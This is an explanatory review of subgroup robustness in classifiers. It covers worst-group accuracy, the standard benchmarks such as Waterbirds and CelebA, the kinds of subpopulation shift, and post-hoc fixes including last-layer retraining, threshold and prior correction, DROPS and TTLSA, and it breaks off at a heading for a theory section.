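# Why subgroup robustness fails under distribution shift, and what post-hoc adaptation can and cannot fix

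## Subgroups, worst-group accuracy and the kinds of shift

A classifier assigns each input to one of a few classes, and researchers usually judge it by its average accuracy on a test set. That average can hide a much higher error rate on a subgroup, a small part of the data. Post-hoc adaptation is the family of remedies that takes the least computation. It leaves most of a trained model unchanged and corrects only its last layer, its decision thresholds or its outputs. Much of the research on the problem starts from one dataset, Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images. Of these, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

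Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. That set includes 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water, according to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025).

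Suppose a rule ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%) but misclassifies all 240 birds on an unusual background. Trained networks do better than this rule but show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The average stays high because they weighted each group by its share of the training set. At those weights, a 40% error rate on waterbirds on land lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

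The network had fitted the 56 training images perfectly, so the failure appears only on new ones. It plausibly learned most images through a shared rule and the exceptions one at a time. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) offers some support, reporting that a fixed disturbance of the inputs flips a fully trained model's predictions far more often on images that go against the background cue than on the rest. Standard training in that paper still reaches only 57.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, though this figure varies greatly with the training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, because the rare images are the first that a model fails to fit when it cannot yet fit everything.

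We can check directly that the background is to blame. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested a model of this kind on the same birds against a plain grey background. The model's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%.

### Groups, features and the parts of a network

In this literature a *group* is usually a combination of a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, written $g = (y, a)$. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the accuracies that a model reaches on the separate groups:

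$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\hat{y}(x) = y\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer. The worst group is often the smallest, but it doesn't have to be. When Sagawa and colleagues made a model favour the small Waterbirds groups too strongly, it did better on those groups but worse on the large ones. Some authors also report *adjusted accuracy*, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer it for their derivations in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* because, unlike a minimum, a mean varies smoothly.

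A *core feature* is information in the input that helps predict the true label in every group, such as the shape of the bird. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the training data but not in every group, such as the background here. *Standard training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), trains the model to minimize its average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. This objective does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, because any cue that works for 95% of the examples lowers the average loss.

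The network has two parts. The *feature extractor* $\phi$ is every layer except the last, and it turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. The *last layer* is a linear classifier that computes a score for each class as $W\phi(x) + b$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A network can therefore represent the bird's shape well in $\phi(x)$ and still misclassify the bird if $W$ gives the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting, the best-known post-hoc correction, refits only $W$ and $b$.

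### Changing shares and the worst group

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the training data as a mixture of groups and the test data as another mixture of the same groups:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

The shares $\alpha_g$ sum to one, and so do the $\beta_g$. In a *subpopulation shift* in this basic sense, the shares change but each $P_g$ stays the same. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set and about 11% of its test set, where the dataset's builders split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds.

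Write $R_g$ for a model's expected loss, or *risk*, on group $g$. Its risk on the test mixture is $\sum_g \beta_g R_g$, so the change from training shares to test shares is

$$\sum_g (\beta_g - \alpha_g)\, R_g$$

If each error counts as a loss of one, the background-only rule has a risk of 0 on the two usual groups and 1 on the two unusual ones. It errs on 5% of the training mixture, 50% of an evenly divided test set, and all of a test set made up of unusual pairings, although the distribution within each group is the same in all three. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general result that the increase in overall risk depends on how far the group shares move, how much the group risks differ, and whether the shares move towards the high-risk groups. If all group risks are equal, changing the shares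 leaves the overall risk the same.

Often nobody knows $\beta$ in advance. A cautious aim is then to keep the risk low under every possible $\beta$, and this turns out to be simpler than it sounds. For a fixed model the $R_g$ are fixed numbers and $\sum_g \beta_g R_g$ is a weighted average of them. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits there. The worst possible mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group:

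$$\sup_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g = \max_g R_g$$

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) trains the whole model on this quantity, estimated from the training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i\,:\,g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high loss come to dominate training. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not at test time.

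The guarantee concerns $P_g$, but the training objective is computed on a finite sample from it. This difference matters for large networks. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy under ordinary settings. Both methods had reduced the loss on every training group nearly to zero, so the worst-case objective had almost nothing left to reduce. Group DRO achieved much higher worst-group accuracy than standard training only when a strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly.

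A test set containing only the worst group is rare in practice, and protecting against one can lower average accuracy. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that someone with good reason to expect shares near $\alpha$ can restrict the set of mixtures accordingly. Benchmark designers nearly always assume no such knowledge, so they rank methods by worst-group accuracy.

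### The four standard benchmarks

Waterbirds and three larger datasets recur throughout the literature. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", because crowd workers often used one when writing contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. The counts below come from Hill and colleagues.

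| Benchmark | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird, waterbird | Land or water background | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond, not blond | Female, male | 162,770 | Blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction, neither | Negation word or none | 206,175 | Entailment with negation: 1,521 (0.7%) |
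| CivilComments | Toxic, not toxic | Identity mentioned or not | 269,038 | Toxic, no identity: 12,731 (4.7%) |

How well the cue predicts the label varies by dataset. In Waterbirds, the background nearly determines the label. In CelebA, gender is strongly predictive only for men, since 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women. The association is much weaker in CivilComments, where 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

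Some details of these datasets affect how far one can trust a score. CivilComments has two versions, and the table describes the one that merges all identities into a single attribute. The other, from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), keeps eight identities separate and lets a comment belong to several groups, so it does not fit the mixture formula. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Waterbirds contains labelling errors. Jo and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that three landbird species are labelled "waterbird", and correcting these labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. The Waterbirds validation set also splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, which the training set does not, so a correction fitted on validation images starts from better balanced data than a random slice of the training set. The CelebA test set has only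 180 blond men. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points for their best worst-group result there, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Someone also has to choose the attribute that defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of a poor choice by training Group DRO on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and four added distractors, including eyeglasses and smiling, for a total of 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the right attribute and 37.8% for standard training. The imperfect substitute kept most of the gain, but lipstick is a close proxy for gender, so the result is little guide to what happens when nobody recorded the relevant attribute.

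### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues treat an input as core features $x_{\text{core}}$ plus attributes $a$. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

They assume that the first factor, the evidence from the core features, is the same in training and test. The second factor is the evidence the attribute adds once the core features are known, and the third is how common the class is. Their four basic shifts are different ways the second and third factors can mislead a model.

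In a *spurious correlation*, an attribute is associated with a label in the training data but not in the test data. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show waterbirds, but 85% of those with a water background do. In the test set, the background does not change the odds that an image shows a waterbird. In the formula, if the core features determined the label with certainty, the second factor would equal one and the background would add no information. A model that weighs the evidence correctly would therefore use the background only when the bird itself leaves the label uncertain.

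*Attribute imbalance* means that some attribute values are scarce in the training data, whatever the label. Yang and colleagues put MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays that they divide by the patients' race and gender, in this category. *Class imbalance* means that some labels are scarce. In CelebA, 85% of the training images show people who are not blond, which biases a model towards that answer when it is unsure.

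Under an *unseen-attribute shift*, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalization, the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training. Living17, one of their datasets, trains on some subtypes of each animal class and tests on others. In the mixture notation, such a group has $\alpha_g = 0$ and $\beta_g > 0$. This shift differs from the other three because group DRO can guard against any $\beta$ only over groups for which it has examples. Without examples, it cannot estimate $R_g$, so the maximum in its objective omits that group. Koh and colleagues therefore reserve "subpopulation shift" for cases where all test groups appear in training, and use "domain generalization" for new groups.

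Real datasets mix the types, so classifying them takes some judgement. Sagawa and colleagues chose MultiNLI as an example of spurious correlation because 76% of its training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Yang and colleagues classify it, also accurately, as attribute imbalance because only about 7% of the pairs contain such a word. They measure the strength of each shift and classify each dataset by its strongest one. For spurious correlation they measure the statistical dependence between attribute and label, and for the two imbalances they measure how even the shares are. A finding about "datasets with attribute imbalance" may therefore concern datasets that also have other types of shift.

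### When the groups themselves change

So far each $P_g$ has stayed fixed. In a *within-group shift*, the test data follow $\sum_g \beta_g Q_g$, where $Q_g$ differs from $P_g$ for at least one group. The examples may look different, as when tissue slides come from a hospital that uses another staining process. Their relation to the label can also change. If moderators adopt a stricter standard for toxicity, some comments that were labeled "not toxic" are now labeled "toxic", so both groups keep their names but contain different comments.

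Jo and colleagues built such shifts into the smallest groups of the standard benchmarks. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, and all of those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% on the shifted data. Part of that fall may reflect blond men with glasses being harder to classify even without a shift, since the two figures come from different test images. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. Accuracy fell much less there, from 94.1% on the original data with corrected labels to 91.7% on the shifted data. The harm from a within-group shift appears to depend on what changes, and it can't be predicted from the group shares.

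The reason is that Group DRO's guarantee covers every mixture of the $P_g$, and a changed group $Q_g$ is generally not one. Jo and colleagues therefore widen the set of distributions to guard against by letting each group's examples move a limited distance in the network's feature space. Groups with fewer examples are allowed to move further. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also extends Group DRO to uncertainty inside the groups. Both approaches require a guess about how far a group might move.

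How a shift is classified depends partly on which attributes the dataset records. Adding glasses as a second attribute to the shifted CelebA data makes blond men with glasses a separate group with no training examples, which turns the within-group shift into an unseen-attribute shift. Several kinds of shift can also occur together. In a satellite-image dataset from Koh and colleagues, the model trains on images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards, so buildings and land use have changed within every region, and the model is scored on its accuracy in the worst region.

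Post-hoc adaptation can refit the last layer on a sample with equal numbers from each group, which changes how much each group's training distribution $P_g$ counts. That sample contains no data from the shifted distribution $Q_g$, so any accuracy the model keeps after a within-group shift depends on whether its features still work on the new examples and whether the last layer happens to use them.

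## How post-hoc corrections work

A post-hoc correction can replace a trained network's last layer, the weights $W$ and $b$, or leave all the weights unchanged and adjust the network's output scores or probabilities. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) tried both in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*. They studied networks with far more parameters than training examples, which fit the training set perfectly but fail on rare groups. They concluded that, at least in some settings, these networks do not need a fundamentally different kind of training, because the bias can lie in the classification layer alone.

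For the first correction, they examined the features with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping close neighbours close. Images from the same group clustered together reasonably well, so the features already held enough information to tell the groups apart. They therefore froze the features and trained only a new classifier on top, for instance on data with most examples of the large groups removed.

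The second correction keeps the old classifier. With two classes, the output comes down to a single score $s(x)$, the score of one class minus that of the other, and the network predicts the first class when $s(x) > 0$. Menon and colleagues noticed that the scores of the groups differed by a consistent shift. If most blond men score slightly below zero for "blond" while other men score far below it, a lower cut-off for men will recover many of the blond ones. The adjusted rule is

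$$\text{predict the first class when } s(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

with one threshold $t_a$ for each attribute value, chosen on a validation set.

Retraining the classifier requires group labels only for the retraining data, whereas the threshold rule requires the attribute of every input it classifies, because the attribute determines which threshold applies. The threshold rule is also much less flexible. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in feature space, and changing the threshold shifts that surface without rotating it. Changing the weights $W$ can rotate it, which is necessary if the model gives the background too much weight relative to the bird.

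### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues developed the retraining idea into deep feature reweighting (DFR). Their main change was to refit the classifier on examples that the network has never seen, rather than on part of the training set as Menon and colleagues had done. They found that this works significantly better. In the standard version, the unseen examples come from the benchmark's validation set. The procedure runs as follows.

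1. Train the whole network on the training set with standard training, without reweighting groups or classes.
2. Discard the last layer. Pass each held-out example through the remaining layers once and store its features.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the held-out examples: all of the smallest group, and a random sample of the same size from every other group.
4. Rescale the features to mean zero and standard deviation one, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
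5. Repeat the draw and the fit until there are ten classifiers, average their weights, and use the average as the new last layer.

The Waterbirds validation set contains 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background. A balanced subset therefore has 4 × 133 = 532 images, while a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each. With more weights than examples, many different linear classifiers can fit the subset perfectly, and the penalty decides among them. Coding the two classes as $\tilde y = +1$ and $-1$, step 4 solves

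$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; C \sum_{i} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\tilde y_i (w^\top \phi(x_i) + b)}\big) \;+\; \|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A penalty of this form sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier can drop features it does not need. The constant $C$ sets the balance, and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. It is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1, fitting on one half of the validation set and keeping the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on the whole set.

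The L1 form of the penalty may matter less than it seems. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports similar performance with a fixed penalty on the squared weights instead.

Step 5 recovers some of the data that step 3 discards. A single balanced subset leaves out 334 of the 467 landbirds on land, but about 96% of the 467 appear at least once across ten random draws. Averaging the ten classifiers' weights is the same as averaging their scores, because all ten are linear in the same features. When groups overlap, as in the version of CivilComments with eight separate identities, Kirichenko and colleagues assign each comment to the smallest group that contains it.

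DFR retrains only the last layer because the balanced data are too few to retrain more of the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds validation data, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer. Retraining only the last layer also needs little compute. Computing the features is the slow part, but it happens only once, and fitting a linear classifier to the stored features of 1.2 million images takes minutes on one graphics processor.

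### Retraining with fewer group labels

DFR needs a group label for every held-out example, so someone must have identified the right attribute beforehand and recorded it. This is often expensive and sometimes impossible. Several variants keep the frozen features and the linear classifier but build the retraining set from weaker information than group labels for every example.

The simplest correction is *class-balanced last-layer retraining*, which LaBonte and colleagues proposed as a baseline. It balances the classes and ignores the attribute. Hill and colleagues describe three usual ways to balance classes. *Subsetting* discards data before training until every class is the size of the smallest. *Upsampling* keeps all the data and draws each training example by picking a class at random with equal probability, then picking an example from that class. *Upweighting* keeps the sampling unchanged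 and multiplies the loss on the rarer class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is about 5.7 for blond people in the CelebA training set. Upsampling and upweighting minimize the same loss on average. LaBonte and colleagues use upsampling for this method and for their implementation of DFR, where they draw groups instead of classes with equal probability.

How closely balancing the classes comes to balancing the groups depends on the held-out set. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA validation set. Balancing the classes raises their share to only 3% of the retraining sample, compared with 25% under DFR, because 94% of the blond people are still women. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and the two methods retrain on nearly the same data.

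If no separate held-out set exists, part of the training data can serve as one. LaBonte and colleagues split the training data at random, train the whole network with class balancing on 95% of it, and refit the last layer on the remaining 5%. They fix all settings in advance, so this version uses no group labels, even for tuning. The split leaves less data for training the network, so they advise it only when the network's performance is stable without that 5%.

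*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses the network's own mistakes as a substitute for group labels. It trains the network on 80% of the training data until it converges, then runs it on the other 20% and records $\hat p_i$, the probability that it gives to the correct class of example $i$. A low $\hat p_i$ suggests that the example goes against the cue the network relies on. Each example receives the weight

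$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

where $\beta_y$ is here one divided by the number of examples of class $y$ in the 20% (not a group share, as it was in the mixture formula). AFR computes the weights once and keeps them fixed while it refits the last layer on

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; W, b) \;+\; \lambda\, \big\|(W,b) - (\hat W, \hat b)\big\|^2$$

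The second term pulls the new layer towards the original one, $(\hat W, \hat b)$. Without it, the classifier might improve on the hard examples but lose too much accuracy on the rest, or it might overfit a small retraining set.

The split matters because a fully trained network gives almost every training image a probability near one. Weights computed on those images would be almost equal within each class, so they would not single out any images. The weights differ noticeably only on images the network has not seen.

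The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour hard examples. At $\gamma = 0$, the exponential factor equals 1 and AFR reduces to class reweighting. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image whose correct class received a probability of 0.1 gets 34 times the weight of an image of the same class at 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that, with this setting on Waterbirds, the four groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although two of them together make up only 5% of the images. Hill and colleagues attribute the gains of both AFR and class-balanced retraining mainly to this implicit balancing of the groups.

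Concentrating the weight on a few examples reduces the effective number of examples, $1/\sum_i \mu_i^2$, which equals the actual number when all weights are equal. On Waterbirds, the effective number drops steeply as $\gamma$ increases to about 6. The 20% split has only about 11 waterbirds on land, so a few images can strongly influence the new classifier.

AFR also needs some group labels, because Qiu and colleagues choose $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, though on Waterbirds five labelled examples were enough for nearly the full gain. A harder limit is that a network's errors do not always identify the group. When they trained a second neural network to turn the first network's predictions and the true class into weights that balance the CelebA groups as well as possible, the weights still did not balance the groups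 fully. Another reweighting scheme that uses only the predictions and the true class is unlikely to do better.

The last of these variants, *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), also economizes on class labels. LaBonte and colleagues start with a pool of held-out examples, score each one with a cost that compares two sets of predictions, and keep the $n$ examples with the highest cost:

$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n} \;\sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

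Here $X$ is the pool, $f$ is one model and $g$ is either a second model or the true labels. The paper tests four versions. Two select the examples with the highest loss, one using the fully trained network and the other using a copy saved early in training. The other two select examples on which two models disagree, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. One of these compares the fully trained network with the same network when some of the inputs to its last layer are randomly switched off, and the other compares it with the early copy.

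Comparing the network with its early copy worked best overall. An early copy has usually learned the simple patterns that hold for most of the data, so the two models tend to disagree on the exceptions. Finding these disagreements requires no labels, so an annotator has to label the class of only the selected examples. LaBonte and colleagues needed as few as 20 of these labels, and less than 3% of the pool. They then finetune the existing last layer on these examples, with the classes balanced, because a new layer trained on so few examples would easily overfit. Like AFR, SELF uses a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings.

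Selecting examples by high loss is less reliable than selecting them by disagreement, because it also picks out mislabelled or unlearnable examples. On MultiNLI, the refitted layer sometimes misclassified every selected high-loss example, even after training on them. LaBonte and colleagues take this as evidence that such examples are too difficult to learn without changing the features.

*Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) describes LEIA, a more recent method that lies between replacing the last layer and correcting the outputs. LEIA first finds a few directions in feature space along which the model's errors concentrate. It then adds a low-rank correction to the class scores, which depends on the features only through those directions. The method leaves the original network unchanged and needs no group labels, but it can repair only what those directions capture.

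### Correcting probabilities for new group shares

The remaining corrections leave the features and the classifier unchanged and adjust the classifier's output probabilities using Bayes' rule. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) applies this calculation to pairs of label and attribute.

Take a group $g = (y, a)$ with share $\alpha_g$ in training and $\beta_g$ in the new setting, and suppose that the inputs within the group follow the same distribution $P_g$ in both. The probability that an input $x$ belongs to group $g$ is then

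$$p_{\text{train}}(g \mid x) = \frac{\alpha_g P_g(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}}(g \mid x) = \frac{\beta_g P_g(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

Dividing the second expression by the first cancels $P_g(x)$, the one quantity that would be very hard to estimate for images. What is left is

$$p_{\text{new}}(g \mid x) = \frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g}\; p_{\text{train}}(g \mid x) \cdot \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)}$$

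The final fraction is the same for every group, so it drops out when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. We therefore multiply the model's probability for each label–attribute pair by the pair's new share divided by its training share, and then normalize. Summing over the attribute values gives the probability of each label.

Suppose a Waterbirds model looks at a bird on a background that is plainly land, and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.90 and "waterbird" 0.10. In training, landbirds on land were 3,498 of the 4,795 images (73.0%) and waterbirds on land were 56 (1.17%). We want the answer for a setting in which all four groups have a share of 25%:

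$$\text{landbird: } 0.90 \times \frac{0.25}{0.730} \approx 0.31, \qquad \text{waterbird: } 0.10 \times \frac{0.25}{0.0117} \approx 2.14$$

Normalizing gives $2.14 / (0.31 + 2.14) \approx 0.87$ for "waterbird". The original probability of 0.10 was already strong evidence for a waterbird, because only one in 63 training images with a land background showed one.

This correction is a threshold rule like that of Menon and colleagues, but its thresholds come from counting training images instead of searching on validation data. On land, where 56 of 3,554 training images show waterbirds, the corrected model answers "waterbird" whenever the original probability of that answer exceeds 1.6%. On water, where 1,057 of 1,241 training images show waterbirds, the original probability has to exceed 85%. Equivalently, the correction adds $\log(\beta_g/\alpha_g)$ to each group's score, which is called *logit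 adjustment*.

The correction needs *calibrated* probabilities, which means that among images that the model gives a 10% chance of being a waterbird, about 10% are waterbirds. Modern networks are often overconfident. If the model in the example had given 0.01 instead of the justified 0.10, the corrected probability would be 0.39 and the answer would still be "landbird". Sun and colleagues therefore calibrate first, dividing all scores by a common constant and adding an offset for each group. They fit these numbers on labelled validation data from the training distribution.

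The calculation also fails under a within-group shift, even with correct shares. The new distribution $Q_g(x)$ replaces $P_g(x)$ in the second formula, so the two no longer cancel.

### DROPS: scaling factors from a validation set

The example took the new shares as given. Often there is only a rough idea of them, such as "about equal, but I would not bet on it". Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, designed their method, DROPS, for this case. In its basic form it deals with classes. Let $r$ be the expected class shares and $\ell_i(f)$ the average loss of a classifier $f$ on class $i$. DROPS looks for a rescaled version of the original model that solves

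$$\min_f \;\max_{q \,:\, D(q, r) \le \delta}\; \sum_i q_i\, \ell_i(f)$$

where $D$ measures how far the shares $q$ have moved from $r$. With $\delta = 0$ this is the average loss at the expected shares. With a very large $\delta$ it is the loss on the worst class. Values in between protect against moderate errors in the guess.

Wei and colleagues prove that the best classifier for this goal has the same form as the prior correction:

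$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_i \; \frac{q_i}{\pi_i}\, \hat\eta_i(x)$$

Here $\hat\eta_i(x)$ is the original model's probability for class $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the share of that class in the original data. DROPS finds the weights $q$ by repeating three steps on a validation set. First, it adjusts $\lambda$, the penalty for moving $q$ away from $r$, raising it if $q$ is further than $\delta$ from $r$ and lowering it if $q$ is closer. Next, it sets $q_i$ in proportion to $r_i\, e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, which gives more weight to classes with high loss $\ell_i$. Finally, it rescales the model's probabilities with the new weights, which changes the losses for the next round. The finished classifier averages the rescaled probabilities over all rounds.

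A smaller $\lambda$ shifts more weight to the class with the higher loss. For example, if two classes have equal expected shares and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, their weights are 0.46 and 0.54 at $\lambda = 5$, close to the equal shares, but 0.17 and 0.83 at $\lambda = 0.5$. None of this changes the network, so one trained model can be used with several values of $\delta$, each with its own factors.

The paper bounds how far DROPS can fall short of the best possible classifier. Part of this bound shrinks as the validation set grows, but the rest is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which more validation data does not reduce.

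There are two versions for groups. One learns a separate set of factors for each attribute value, so it needs the attribute at test time, which is realistic when the attribute is, say, the type of sensor that took the picture. The other applies the same factors to every input. Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, so the second version needs only one number, the multiplier on one class's probability. Wei and colleagues tuned it using validation data with group labels.

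The thresholds from the prior correction suggest that one multiplier can be enough when they all lie on the same side of one half. For equal group shares in CelebA, the "blond" threshold should be 24% for women and 2% for men, the proportions of blond people among each in training. Both are below one half, so one multiplier moves both in the right direction. In Waterbirds, the thresholds are 1.6% on land and 85% on water. Any multiplier that helps waterbirds on land makes the model worse on landbirds on water, and no single multiplier can undo the link between bird and background. Wei and colleagues also apply DROPS on top of DFR, so that the new last layer corrects for the background and the multiplier corrects for the remaining class imbalance.

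### Estimating the new shares from unlabelled data

A hospital or website that starts using a model soon has plenty of new inputs, though nobody has labelled them. The test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA) of Sun and colleagues uses these inputs to estimate the new shares $\beta$ and then applies the prior correction. The estimate comes from *expectation maximization*, a standard method that alternates between guessing the hidden groups and updating the shares. Write $\pi_g$ for the current estimate of $\beta_g$ and start it at the training share $\alpha_g$. For each of the $N$ new inputs, the first step computes the corrected group probabilities under the current estimate:

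$$r_{n,g} = \frac{(\pi_g/\alpha_g)\; p_{\text{train}}(g \mid x_n)}{\sum_h (\pi_h/\alpha_h)\; p_{\text{train}}(h \mid x_n)}$$

The second step replaces each share with the average of these probabilities over the inputs, $\pi_g \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_{n,g}$. The two steps repeat until the shares stop changing. Under weak conditions, the quantity they maximize has a single maximum, so the starting point does not affect the result.

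In a made-up batch of ten birds on land backgrounds, the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.10 for five doubtful birds and 0.0001 for the other five. The estimate of the waterbird share on land starts at the training value of 1.6%. The first round raises it to 5%, the average of the model's own probabilities. The higher share raises the corrected probabilities for the five doubtful birds, which raises the share again, to 13%, then 26%, until it settles near 42%. By then each of the five has a corrected probability of about 0.83. The estimate rises without any labels because the batch contains far more doubtful birds than would be expected from the training shares.

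The same reasoning goes wrong if the birds are hard to identify for some other reason, such as bad light. The algorithm can account for unusual inputs only by changing the shares, so it does this even if the appearance of the images changed instead.

TTLSA requires more of the original training than the other corrections do. The network has to predict the attribute as well as the label, so the training set needs attribute labels, and the method cannot be applied to a finished classifier that outputs only "landbird" or "waterbird". Sun and colleagues report good results in a preliminary experiment with up to 90% of these labels missing, after a model trained on a small, fully labelled part of the data had filled them in. They also use logit adjustment during training, so that the network learns as if all groups were equally common. Otherwise it might rely so heavily on the background that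 it never learned the bird's features, and rescaling its outputs could not fix that.

The methods also differ in aim, since DFR is meant to make the last layer rely less on the background, whereas TTLSA uses the background as far as it is informative in the new setting. Sun and colleagues compare this to reading a positive medical test, where the chance that the patient is ill depends on how common the disease is among people with the same background. TTLSA should improve average accuracy when the estimated shares are right, but it does not protect the worst group. For worst-group tests, they skip the estimation and keep the equal shares. They also acknowledge that some standards of equal treatment forbid basing a prediction on an attribute such as a patient's sex.

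The table shows what each correction changes and what it requires. The last column lists what must stay the same between fitting the correction and using it.

| Method | What it changes | Labels it needs after or beyond ordinary training | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retraining (Menon and colleagues) | Last layer | Group labels on the retraining data | Inputs within each group |
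| Threshold correction (Menon and colleagues) | One threshold per attribute value | Group labels on validation data; attribute of every new input | Scores within each group |
| DFR | Last layer | Group labels on the held-out set | Inputs within each group |
| Class-balanced retraining | Last layer | Class labels on the held-out set | Inputs within each class, including the mix of attributes |
| AFR | Last layer | Class labels on the held-out set; a few group labels for tuning | Inputs within each group |
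| SELF, by disagreement | Last layer | Class labels for the selected examples; a few group labels for tuning | Inputs within each group |
| Prior correction | Output probabilities | Old and new group shares; attribute of every new input, or a model that predicts it | Inputs within each group |
| DROPS, same factors for all inputs | One factor per class | Class labels on validation data; group labels for tuning | Inputs within each class, including the mix of attributes |
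| DROPS, factors by attribute | One factor per class and attribute value | Group labels on validation data; attribute of every new input | Inputs within each group |
| TTLSA | Output probabilities, for each batch of new data | Attribute labels in training; none on the new data | Inputs within each group |

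## Theory: what reweighting and retraining can and cannot achieve

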